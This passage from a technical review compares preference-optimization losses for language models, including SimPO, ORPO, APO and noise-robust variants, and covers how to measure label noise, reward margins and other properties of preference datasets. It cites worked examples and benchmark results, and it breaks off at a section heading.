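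Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses the average per token instead:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. The push has the same shape as DPO's, but SimPO divides it by the length of each response, so each token in a 400-token story gets a quarter of the push it would get in a 100-token story. The method assumes that differences in length are mostly a nuisance. If all responses have the same length, the division only rescales β, and this advantage over DPO disappears.

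SimPO also drops the reference model. Its loss compares how likely the two responses are now, per token, instead of how far each has moved from the reference model. In the IPO example with odds of 3,000 to one, SimPO would keep pushing strongly until the preferred response was ahead. But the loss doesn't hold the policy near its starting point, which fits the earlier finding that SimPO moved further from the SFT model than length-normalised DPO did. This is useful when the reference model is poor and the labels are reliable, but riskier when the reference model is good and there are few pairs. Raheja and Pochhi nevertheless recommend SimPO as the default for most developers, so it may belong in a general approach as much as in a portfolio of methods.

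### ORPO and CPO: when the preferred responses are worth imitating

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and contrastive preference optimization (CPO) also work without a reference model, but they add the SFT loss on the preferred response. CPO, which came out of research on machine translation, uses

−log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x)

ORPO also adds a weighted comparison to the SFT loss, but it compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is a response's average probability per token.

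The SFT term in CPO prevents a side effect of DPO described earlier, in which training halves the finished story's probability and cuts the unfinished one's to a tenth. Halving the finished story's probability raises the SFT term by log 2, or 0.69. CPO's first term falls by at most β · log 5, which is 0.16 at β = 0.1. The total loss rises, so training moves away from this outcome.

ORPO's SFT term pushes the policy towards the preferred response however well the policy already ranks the pair. This makes sense when experts wrote the preferred responses, or when the model has had no separate SFT stage, since ORPO is meant to combine SFT and preference training. In the mathematics test above, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that ORPO scored 36.5%, below both DPO and the SFT model that all the methods started from (39.0%). On a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ORPO scored 47.5% and DPO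 44.1%. The model had already been through SFT, so the experiment did not test ORPO in the situation that suits it best.

### Anchored preference optimization

Imitating the preferred responses does harm when the model already writes better ones. This can happen when a developer trains a strong new model on an old dataset. If both frog stories were worse than what the model would write unaided, raising the probability of the preferred one would lower the quality of the model's output.

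Anchored preference optimization (APO, 2024) has a separate variant for each of the two situations. Let r_w and r_l be β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's probability, for the preferred and rejected responses respectively.

- **APO-zero** uses the loss −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l). It raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, and it suits preferred responses that are better than the model's own.
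- **APO-down** uses the loss σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l). At first it lowers only the rejected response. Once a gap has opened, it lowers the preferred response as well, so probability moves from both to other responses. It suits a model that already beats the preferred responses.

DPO doesn't specify whether training should make the preferred response more or less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. With APO, the developer chooses a variant by comparing the model's own responses with the preferred ones. This is a simple selector whose only feature is that comparison, which depends on both the dataset and the model. The same dataset can call for APO-zero with a weak model and APO-down with a strong one, so an instance in Rice's sense would have to be a dataset together with a base model.

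### Correcting for label noise

Several specialized losses are designed to handle label noise. Suppose labelers swap each label with a known probability ε below one half. Let ℓ(w,l) be the loss on a correctly labeled pair and ℓ(l,w) the loss with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss is a times the loss on the pair as labeled plus b times the loss on the swapped pair. The developer looks for values of a and b that make its average over the noise equal ℓ(w,l).

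With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the corrected loss is a · ℓ(w,l) + b · ℓ(l,w). With probability ε the label is wrong, and a and b change places. The average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] · ℓ(w,l) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] · ℓ(l,w)

The first bracket must equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(w,l) − ε · ℓ(l,w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

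Robust DPO (rDPO) applies this correction to DPO's loss. If 30% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.3), the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. For a pair with z = 1, the DPO loss is 0.31 in the right order and 1.31 in the wrong one. The rDPO loss is then 1.75 × 0.31 − 0.75 × 1.31, or about −0.44, if the label is correct, and about 2.06 if it is wrong. The average, with 70% of labels correct and 30% wrong, is 0.31, which equals the DPO loss on clean data.

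The developer has to supply ε, and estimating it is a problem in itself. If the developer assumes ε̂, the average loss becomes

[ (1 − ε − ε̂) · ℓ(w,l) + (ε − ε̂) · ℓ(l,w) ] / (1 − 2ε̂)

Overestimating the noise rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the developer assumes a rate of 0.3. If the true rate is 0.4, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the correction has removed only part of the noise, and the result is the same as using plain DPO on data with 25% noise. If the true rate is 0.1, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The swapped loss grows without limit as the margin widens, so its negative weight lets training keep lowering the total loss by making the policy more extreme.

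Even with the right ε, the correction is guaranteed only on average. A dataset usually has one label per pair, and at ε = 0.3 the corrected loss pushes towards the recorded label on each pair with a strength between 0.75 and 1.75. Unlike DPO's, this push doesn't fade as the model fits the label, so a large model that can memorise individual pairs will keep learning the wrong labels along with the right ones.

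### Symmetric losses

A developer can avoid estimating ε by using a loss for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. The average loss under noise is then

(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK

For the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), the sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always 1, so label noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant without changing which policy minimizes it. DPO's logistic loss lacks this property because the same sum varies with z, from 1.39 at z = 0 to 4.04 at z = 4.

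The losses push on a pair's margin in very different ways. The rows below use different scales, so only the pattern within each row matters.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| IPO | 9 | 1 | −7 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid loss has the same bell shape as KTO and the same weakness of giving too little weight to pairs that are correct but hard. It also recovers only the order of responses, not the size of the reward differences between them.

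*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to one-sided errors, such as those of a labeler who favours answers from a famous model regardless of quality. Randomly swapping the positions of the two responses turns such errors into symmetric noise at the average error rate. The proof assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the pair, but in real data, labelers make more mistakes when the two responses are similar in quality.

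They tested the losses by flipping labels. In the first test, small networks learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits which digit in a pair was larger. In the second, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. An AI judge then compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives percentages, with a column for each share of labels flipped.

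| Test | Loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | Logistic | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| | Sigmoid | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Anthropic HH, win rate | DPO | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| | rDPO | 84.4 | – | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| | Sigmoid | 85.8 | – | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | DPO | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
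| | rDPO | 60.4 | – | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| | Sigmoid | 63.3 | – | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss kept its accuracy much better on digits, and its lead over DPO on UltraFeedback grew from 3.0 points to 5.2, but it also led when Nishimori and colleagues flipped no labels. A selector choosing between the two losses would have picked the sigmoid loss every time, so the result favours replacing DPO with a better general method more than switching between the two. The experiment used β = 0.1 for every method, and tuning it separately for each might have changed the gaps.

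Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH are wrong before any are deliberately flipped. If so, flipping 40% of the labels brings the total to about 45%, since some flips repair existing mistakes. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO only the rate of flips they had added, so at best it could undo those flips and leave the original noise. Although rDPO's correction is right on average, it did not achieve even that in a real training run, and win rates fell almost exactly as DPO's did.

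Im and Li show that the damage from noise depends on how tightly clustered and well separated the good and bad examples are, as well as on the noise rate. They modelled these examples as two clusters in the space of a language model's internal representations. When the clusters are tight and far apart, the policy ranks new pairs almost perfectly even at noise rates approaching one half, provided there are enough samples. When the clusters overlap more, the required number of samples grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. This factor quadruples when the noise rate rises from 30% to 40%.

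Im and Li propose measuring the separation before training and using a noise-aware loss if it is poor. Their experiments support measuring it first. Accuracy held up longer on a well-separated dataset than on a poorly separated one, and the same data were better separated in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one. But DPO, IPO and SLiC all showed the same pattern, so separation did not help to choose among them. Im and Li left noise-aware losses for later work.

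### Four cases for RLHF and DPO

The choice between RLHF and DPO also depends on what the networks can represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods assuming unlimited data and perfect training. They judged each policy by its true reward minus the usual KL penalty. Which method performed better depended on whether the reward model could represent the true reward and whether the policy model could represent the best policy.

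1. **Both can.** RLHF and DPO reach the same best policy. This is the case that the original derivation of DPO covers.
2. **Only the reward model can.** RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better. It learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy within the network's limits. DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best predict the labels, and when no available policy predicts them perfectly, that may be a different one.
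3. **Only the policy can.** DPO does at least as well, and sometimes strictly better. RLHF loses information in the reward model and then optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO goes directly from the labels to the best policy.
4. **Neither can.** If the two networks can express exactly the same set of rewards, RLHF and DPO tie. Otherwise either can win.

The paper also considers online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs during training and a judge labels them. Online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO in the fourth case when the networks are equally expressive. In the second case it cannot beat RLHF, and in some settings it does no better than ordinary DPO.

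Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on a language model with 774 million parameters, using another model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last part. RLHF beat online DPO with the weak policy and lost to it with the weak reward model. RLHF also lost when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. They ran each experiment three times.

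The four cases describe how the networks relate to a true reward that nobody can observe. They are not properties of the preference data, so a selector cannot use them as features. They do explain why published comparisons of RLHF and DPO can disagree without either being wrong. Shi and colleagues consider the second case more likely for networks of equal size, because the policy has the harder task. It has to choose each token according to everything that might follow it, whereas a reward model only has to judge a finished response.

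### Sparse rewards and limited data

This difference also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues built an example with two-token responses, in which each token has d measurable features but the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. This sparsity can reduce the data needed to learn the reward model but not the policy, because the policy's choice of first token must also reflect how the reference model would continue, which can depend on all d features.

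With n comparisons, the squared error in the estimated reward differences is of order k · log d / n for RLHF's reward model and d / n for DPO. If d = 10,000 and k = 20, then k · log d is about 184, so DPO's error is about 54 times as large and DPO would need about 54 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Both expressions leave out constants, which could make the true factor much larger or smaller.

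The theorem's conditions also make it less useful in practice. Its bound on DPO holds only when n is at least of order d², which here is 100 million comparisons. The favourable rate for RLHF requires an estimator that takes k, the maximum number of features that matter, as an input and finds the best set of that size. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 features among 10,000. A method that a computer can run efficiently is guaranteed only the square root of that rate, √(k · log d / n). At n = 100 million this is about 0.0014, while DPO's rate, d / n, is 0.0001. The efficient method's guarantee is therefore weaker than DPO's rate at every sample size where the bound on DPO holds, although the method may do better than its guarantee.

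Real rewards may also be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features mattered. With d = 10,000, that is 420 to 750 features, and DPO's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 54 to a factor between 1.4 and 2.6, again ignoring constants. Their experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs provides more direct evidence. A separately trained reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implied rewards did, and this advantage appeared as the number of pairs fell. This supports using a separate reward model when data are scarce, whether or not sparsity is the reason.

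### Coverage and online data

More labels for the same responses do not help with responses that the dataset leaves out. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and comparisons of only the first two. The loss fixes only the ratio between the first two probabilities. If the right ratio is 2 to 1, the policy (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has the same loss as (0.06, 0.03, 0.91), which produces the unjudged response 91% of the time. They use the example for IPO, but the DPO loss depends on the same ratio and has the same problem.

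Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses a policy might write. If a policy gives some kind of answer 50% of the time and that kind makes up 1% of the data, the ratio between the two is 50. Global coverage means that such ratios, on average, stay within a fixed limit for every possible policy. Partial coverage requires this only for the best policy. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

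If an RLHF policy drifts towards the third response in the example, that response starts to appear in training, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. The reward model was trained on the same incomplete pairs, so its score may be wrong. The penalty needs no labels, because it only compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimization, can therefore apply a KL penalty to new responses from the policy, while applying the DPO loss to the fixed pairs.

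A developer with narrow data therefore has a reason to choose a method that generates responses during training, even if the labels have no errors. Coverage also depends on the model, since a dataset that covers what one model tends to write may miss much of what another writes. Online DPO needs a judge to compare the new responses, so a developer with a fixed set of comparisons and no trusted judge cannot use it, even if coverage is poor.

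## Measuring the properties of a preference dataset

Preference datasets rarely record properties such as label noise, response quality or response length, so a developer who wants to choose a training method based on these properties has to measure them first.

| Property | How to measure it | Extra work | Changes with the model being trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Judge a sample of pairs again, or compare the labels with a reward model | Some human time, or one scoring pass | No |
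| Annotator disagreement | Have several people label the same pairs | Several times the labelling cost | No |
| Explicit reward margin | Subtract a reward model's scores for the two responses | One scoring pass | No |
| Implicit reward margin | Subtract the policy's own scores for them | One pass through the policy | Yes |
| Quality mix | Have a language model grade prompts and a reward model grade responses | One pass through each | The grades don't, but their meaning does |
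| Length correlation | Count tokens | Almost none | No |
| Distance from the model's outputs | Compute how probable the responses are under the model | One pass through the model | Yes |

### Label noise

Having careful people judge a random sample again is fairly cheap. If they disagree with the original label on 25% of 400 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, and 400 pairs is under 1% of a dataset of 60,000. It is harder to turn the disagreement into a noise rate, because the second labelers make mistakes too. If the original labels are wrong with probability ε, the new ones with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, the two sets disagree on a share

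d = ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e

InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another 27.4% of the time. If one labeler in each comparison never erred, the other's error rate would be 27.4%. If both erred equally often, each would have an error rate of about 16%. If they disagreed only because their tastes differed, the error rate would be zero. A noise-corrected loss needs the error rate, which can't be determined from the disagreement rate alone.

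A reward model can take the place of the second labeler. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used one to score both responses in every pair of five public datasets. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. If d is 25%, the formula gives a noise rate of 19% when the reward model errs on 10% of pairs, but 8% when it errs on 20%. The reward model and the labeler probably don't make mistakes independently, since close pairs are hard for people and reward models alike, and this reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets. Shared mistakes lower d, so the formula underestimates the noise.

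*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data, several of which can also detect noise. One has GPT-4o score both responses. Another trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the smallest average margin. A third uses six public reward models and flags a pair when most of them score the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li either deleted the flagged pairs or swapped their labels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

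If the flagged labels were only reversed, swapping them would repair the data. On Anthropic HH, swapping the labels that the majority vote flagged raised the average score from 6.0 to 7.0, nearly as much as deleting those pairs (7.3). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, deletion raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, but swapping cut it to 3.2. The same detector therefore seems to find mostly reversed labels in one dataset and other faults in another. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, a human-rated dataset, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. A developer who used the flagged share as ε in rDPO would be treating such faults as reversed labels. Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not determine what share of the flagged pairs was mislabelled.

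### Annotator disagreement

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement between annotators is often systematic and not just random error. Measuring it also requires more ratings where it matters most. The error in an average rating is roughly proportional to the spread of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, so a response whose ratings are twice as spread out needs four times as many ratings for the same precision.

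When each pair has only one label, Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations, and they check this estimate against human ratings. But a reward model's scores can be stable on a question that divides people, so low variation is weak evidence of agreement. A developer who only needs the disagreement rate for the whole dataset can have five people label each of 500 random pairs. Those 2,500 labels would give a usable estimate, but they would not show which of the remaining pairs are contested.

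### Two kinds of reward margin

The reward margin is meant to measure how much better the preferred response is. The explicit margin is computed from a reward model and the implicit margin from the policy. Under DPO, the implicit margin equals β times the margin h defined earlier. Previous work had found that models improve when they train on pairs with large explicit margins or small implicit ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that these two selection rules can contradict each other. For example, if both margins are large, the first rule keeps the pair and the second discards it.

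They combined the two into one score, which they call alignment potential:

|r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)| − |r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)|

Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. A pair scores high when its two responses differ widely in r but not yet in r̂. The absolute values limit the effect of the reward model's mistakes. In one pair, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 and the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average on that scale, and the mislabelled pair would look extremely valuable. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

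Huang and colleagues selected the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs by this score and trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat prompts with an AI judge, the two models' length-controlled win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than those of the same models trained on a random 40%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection, but by less.

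Djuhera and colleagues got a less favourable result for large explicit margins. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only pairs with margins above the 60th percentile lowered two models' average benchmark scores by 1.08 and 0.67 points. Keeping every pair on which the reward model agreed with the label, regardless of margin size, raised them by 0.72 and 0.37 points. The findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared their selection with a random subset of the same size, while Djuhera and colleagues compared theirs with the full dataset. Large-margin pairs may be better than average but still not make up for the loss of the others.

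The size of a margin also depends on the reward model. When Djuhera and colleagues scored two datasets with a second reward model, the margins had a similar distribution but more extreme values at both ends. A developer using a rule such as "use this method if the average margin exceeds 2" would therefore need to recalibrate it whenever they changed reward models.

### Quality and length

The quality of a preference dataset has to be measured for a specific task. Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade every prompt for clarity and difficulty and sort it into one of 12 task categories. More than 75% of prompts were good or excellent in four of the datasets, while 35% of those in HelpSteer2 were average or worse. But a dataset with excellent prompts can make a model worse at other subjects. Training on the code-only dataset raised a Llama model's score on a programming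 test from 57.9 to 70.7 and lowered its score on science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

Length is the easiest property to measure. A short program can count the tokens in every response and calculate how often the preferred response is longer. If it is longer in 70% of pairs, the labelers may favour length for its own sake, or the longer answers may be more complete. SimPO's length correction helps in the first case and may discard useful information in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs people to judge the content separately from the length.

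### The same data with different models

Some of these properties can only be measured relative to a particular model. One is the distance between the dataset's responses and the model's own outputs. The developer can estimate it by comparing the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the dataset's responses with the average it assigns to its own. The quality mix is also relative to the model, as the choice between the two APO variants showed.

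The implicit margin is also awkward to use, because it is zero for every pair until DPO training starts. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using SimPO's length-normalised score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead trained the model for an epoch (one pass through the data) before measuring the margin. A selector that used their approach would need a short training run before it could choose a method for the main one.

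Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which pairs actually help a given model. They estimated a pair's influence with the product

influence(pair) ≈ g_val · g_pair

where g_pair is the gradient of the loss on that pair (how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters) and g_val is the average gradient over a validation set. If the two point the same way, a training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss.

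They computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, divided the pairs into thirds, and continued DPO training on each third. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The lowest-influence third made the models worse at ranking held-out pairs. The highest-influence third helped at first, but then the held-out loss rose as the models became overconfident on a few pairs and worse on many others. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to imperfect validation labels, since a pair that fits them extremely well may be fitting their errors.

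Computing influence took about 10 hours for a model with 1 billion parameters. Two faster scores took five minutes, not counting the training they require. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and under a copy that has also trained on the validation set. Each correlated with influence at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in the reported examples. At these speeds, scoring 60,000 pairs would take about three days with influence and an hour with the faster scores.

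When trained on the 64% of pairs in the middle range of both low-compute scores, Llama-3.1-8B beat its SFT version in 87.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 78.4% with all the data and 83.8% with an equally large subset chosen by a reward model. The subsets the scores selected for two models overlapped more when the models were from the same family. A fixed filter based on GPT-4 scores also affected models differently. On AlpacaEval, it raised Llama's win rate by 2.7 points and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged. On the much smaller Vicuna-Bench, it raised Llama's by 6.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 10.

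Grossly bad pairs may still harm every model, while the value of the remaining pairs varies with what each model already does well. Yeh and Li applied their majority-vote filter, which doesn't depend on the model being trained, to data for five base models. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the average score of all five on Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer2, it clearly helped one model, left one unchanged and made three worse.

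The same dataset may fall in different data regimes for two base models, so a selector can't simply reuse one model's measurements for the other.

### Changing the data and keeping the method

A developer can also use these measurements to improve the data without changing the training method. Djuhera and colleagues did this with DPO, combining their five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix.

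1. They kept a pair if its prompt was good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and if the reward model agreed with the label.
2. From these, they dropped the pairs whose preferred response fell in the bottom quarter of its dataset by reward. For the code-only dataset, they dropped the bottom 80%.
3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs.
4. They added back 17,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics and code, and 3,000 that involved finding information or reasoning.

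The best of the original datasets, TuluDPO, has about 273,000 pairs. Training on it gave a Llama model an average of 53.96 across 14 benchmarks. The 170,000-pair version of UltraMix gave 54.16, and the final 190,000-pair version gave 56.04. The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs. No filter used alone beat TuluDPO, so no single measurement explains the gain.

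Djuhera and colleagues took the fourth step in response to weak coding and instruction-following scores, then tested the new version on the same benchmarks. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those benchmarks. They used only DPO, so their results don't show whether the same mixture would suit KTO or SimPO.

Yeh and Li's results allow a rough comparison of changing the data and changing the method, since they also trained their Llama model with eight algorithms on four datasets. On the uncleaned data, DPO had the highest average score on three of the four datasets. Choosing the best algorithm for each dataset would have improved on DPO by only 0.10 points on average. Keeping DPO and deleting the pairs flagged by majority vote gained 0.98 points.

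That comparison is somewhat biased towards cleaning. The majority vote was the best of 13 cleaning methods, and it relies on reward models whose scores may resemble those of the reward model used to evaluate the results. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run. Even so, the difference is tenfold, so a developer with limited time should probably clean the data before comparing losses.

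### Whether cleaning brings the choice of method back

The two policies are hard to separate because the benefit of a cleaning method can depend on the algorithm. Yeh and Li tested the majority vote and a filter that keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts. They report that ORPO and AOT, a method that compares whole distributions of rewards, usually did better after the majority vote, while KTO and rDPO usually did better with the complex prompts. They suggest that ORPO and AOT gain most from removing noise because they are sensitive to it, while KTO and rDPO already tolerate noise and so gain more from informative prompts.

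The pattern is weaker than this account implies. For rDPO, each filter gave the higher average score on two of the four datasets. For ORPO, GPT-4o favored each filter on two datasets. GPT-4o's verdicts come from 200 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about three points, and many of the differences are no larger than that. The average scores and GPT-4o's verdicts can also conflict. After the majority vote, CPO's average score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.9 to 4.3, yet GPT-4o rated the new model's answers at least as good as the old one's in 70.5% of comparisons.

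Counting each dataset once uncleaned and once with each filter gives 12 cases. DPO had the best average score in seven of them. Picking the best algorithm for each case would have beaten DPO by an average of 0.28 points, but two-thirds of that gain comes from one case. On the cleaned UltraFeedback data, ORPO scored 6.5 and no other algorithm exceeded 4.3. Without that case, the gain is 0.10 points, about the same as the gain on uncleaned data alone.

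In principle, cleaning brings back the selection problem and makes it larger, because 13 cleaning methods and eight algorithms give 104 combinations for each dataset. But a developer can use the same combination for every dataset. The majority vote followed by DPO came within 0.26 points of the best combination on every dataset except UltraFeedback, where the unusual ORPO result was far ahead. A general policy can therefore include a standard cleaning method as well as a standard loss, and these results give little reason to vary either.

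### Measurements that could support a decision

Token counts, duplicate rates and the presence or absence of pairs are reliable enough to act on. A large difference between two datasets measured with the same tools probably is too. If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels in one dataset and 95% in another, the model alone is unlikely to explain the gap unless one dataset is much further from the model's training data.

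Estimating a noise rate to within a few percentage points is much harder, and the result of a rule with a sharp threshold, such as using rDPO above 20% noise, would often depend on the choice of reward model. Implicit margins and influence scores depend on the base model and its training time, so they are better suited to picking pairs for one training run than to describing a dataset.

SAT researchers could build selectors partly because they had a shared set of features. SATzilla computed its 48 features from the problem itself, so two teams running the same program would get nearly the same numbers. Preference data have no agreed set of features. A standard would have to specify the reward models, grading prompts and sampling procedure, and include separate entries for each base model.

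Some of the data needed to match methods to datasets already exists. Djuhera and colleagues released their grades and reward scores for every pair in five datasets, but trained only with DPO. Yeh and Li compared eight algorithms across 96 combinations of algorithm, dataset and filter, but without a matching set of dataset features. The two studies share only two datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, whereas SATzilla's designers had 4,811 problems to learn from.

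## Whether the best method changes with data, task and model size

Choosing a method for each dataset helps only if the best method changes from one dataset to another. If DPO beats KTO by ten points on one dataset and by one point on another, the gap changes, but a developer should still use DPO for both. The useful evidence therefore comes from studies that train models with many methods under the same conditions.

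### Twenty variants of DPO on one dataset

Li held almost everything except the loss fixed. Every model came from the open Qwen 2.5 family and was trained on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The preference pairs came from models' own answers to the training problems. The study included about 240 training runs.

The largest experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters with each of 20 methods from the DPO family, using five random seeds per method. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on the test problems, compared with 53.9% for ORPO, the best method, and 38.2% for SimPO, the worst.

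Taken alone, ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO is significant at the usual 5% level, because chance would produce a difference that large only about 1.3% of the time. But Li compared 19 variants with DPO. If none of them really differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant would still be 62% (1 − 0.95¹⁹). The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.26%. No variant that scored above DPO, including ORPO, meets that threshold. The only variant that does is SimPO, which scored below DPO.

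This result doesn't show that the losses are equivalent. A four-point lead failed to reach the threshold, so five runs per variant cannot rule out differences of that size. Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, but the data don't support that precision. The runs also may not have been independent, because 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds.

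### SimPO at different model sizes

Li also compared methods across four model sizes. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. In SGRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how each one scores relative to the group.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
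| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO moves from last place at the three smaller sizes to first at 7B. Much of this change comes from the scoring, although Li presents it as a complete reversal caused by scale. The table uses strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it has the prescribed format. Before any of this training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, which also extracts answers in other formats. Its low strict score exaggerates the effect of scale. DPO gains more than 65 points between 3B and 7B under strict scoring, but 42 under flexible scoring.

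At 7B, flexible scoring also removes SimPO's lead. DPO comes first with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). Li acknowledges that format drives the reversal. The reversal may still matter to a developer who needs answers in a fixed format, but it doesn't show that SimPO makes large models better at maths.

SimPO's poor results on small models may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin γ = 0.5. To meet that margin, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by γ/β = 5, which means its tokens must be about 148 times as probable on a geometric average. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) report in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that SimPO's designers recommend a γ/β ratio of 0.5, a tenth of Li's. When Gorbatovski's team tuned SimPO, the best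 β was between 0.5 and 2 for chat and summaries, and 20 for maths.

The evidence at 7B is also weaker than at the smaller sizes. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model, but trained all the parameters of the smaller models in the table. That difference probably matters little, since switching to LoRA at 3B changed no method's score by more than 1.6 points. The number of runs matters more. The repeated 7B runs of DPO and SimPO gave identical scores, so they amount to one run each. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could be chance even under strict scoring. The comparison at 3B and 7B also omits SGRPO, the best method at 1.5B.

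### The same models on other tasks

Li tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The scores of SFT and four other methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. The order also changed, with SimPO rising from fifth to second and SGRPO falling from first to fourth. The new order could easily be random, because with 5,000 test problems and scores near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is more than the entire spread on MATH.

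On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were within 0.3 points of the original model's 59.3%. The methods tied because training on school maths hardly changed the results. They might not tie if the models were trained on data meant for those tasks, but Li's experiments can't show this because they trained every model on maths problems.

### Eight methods with similar tuning

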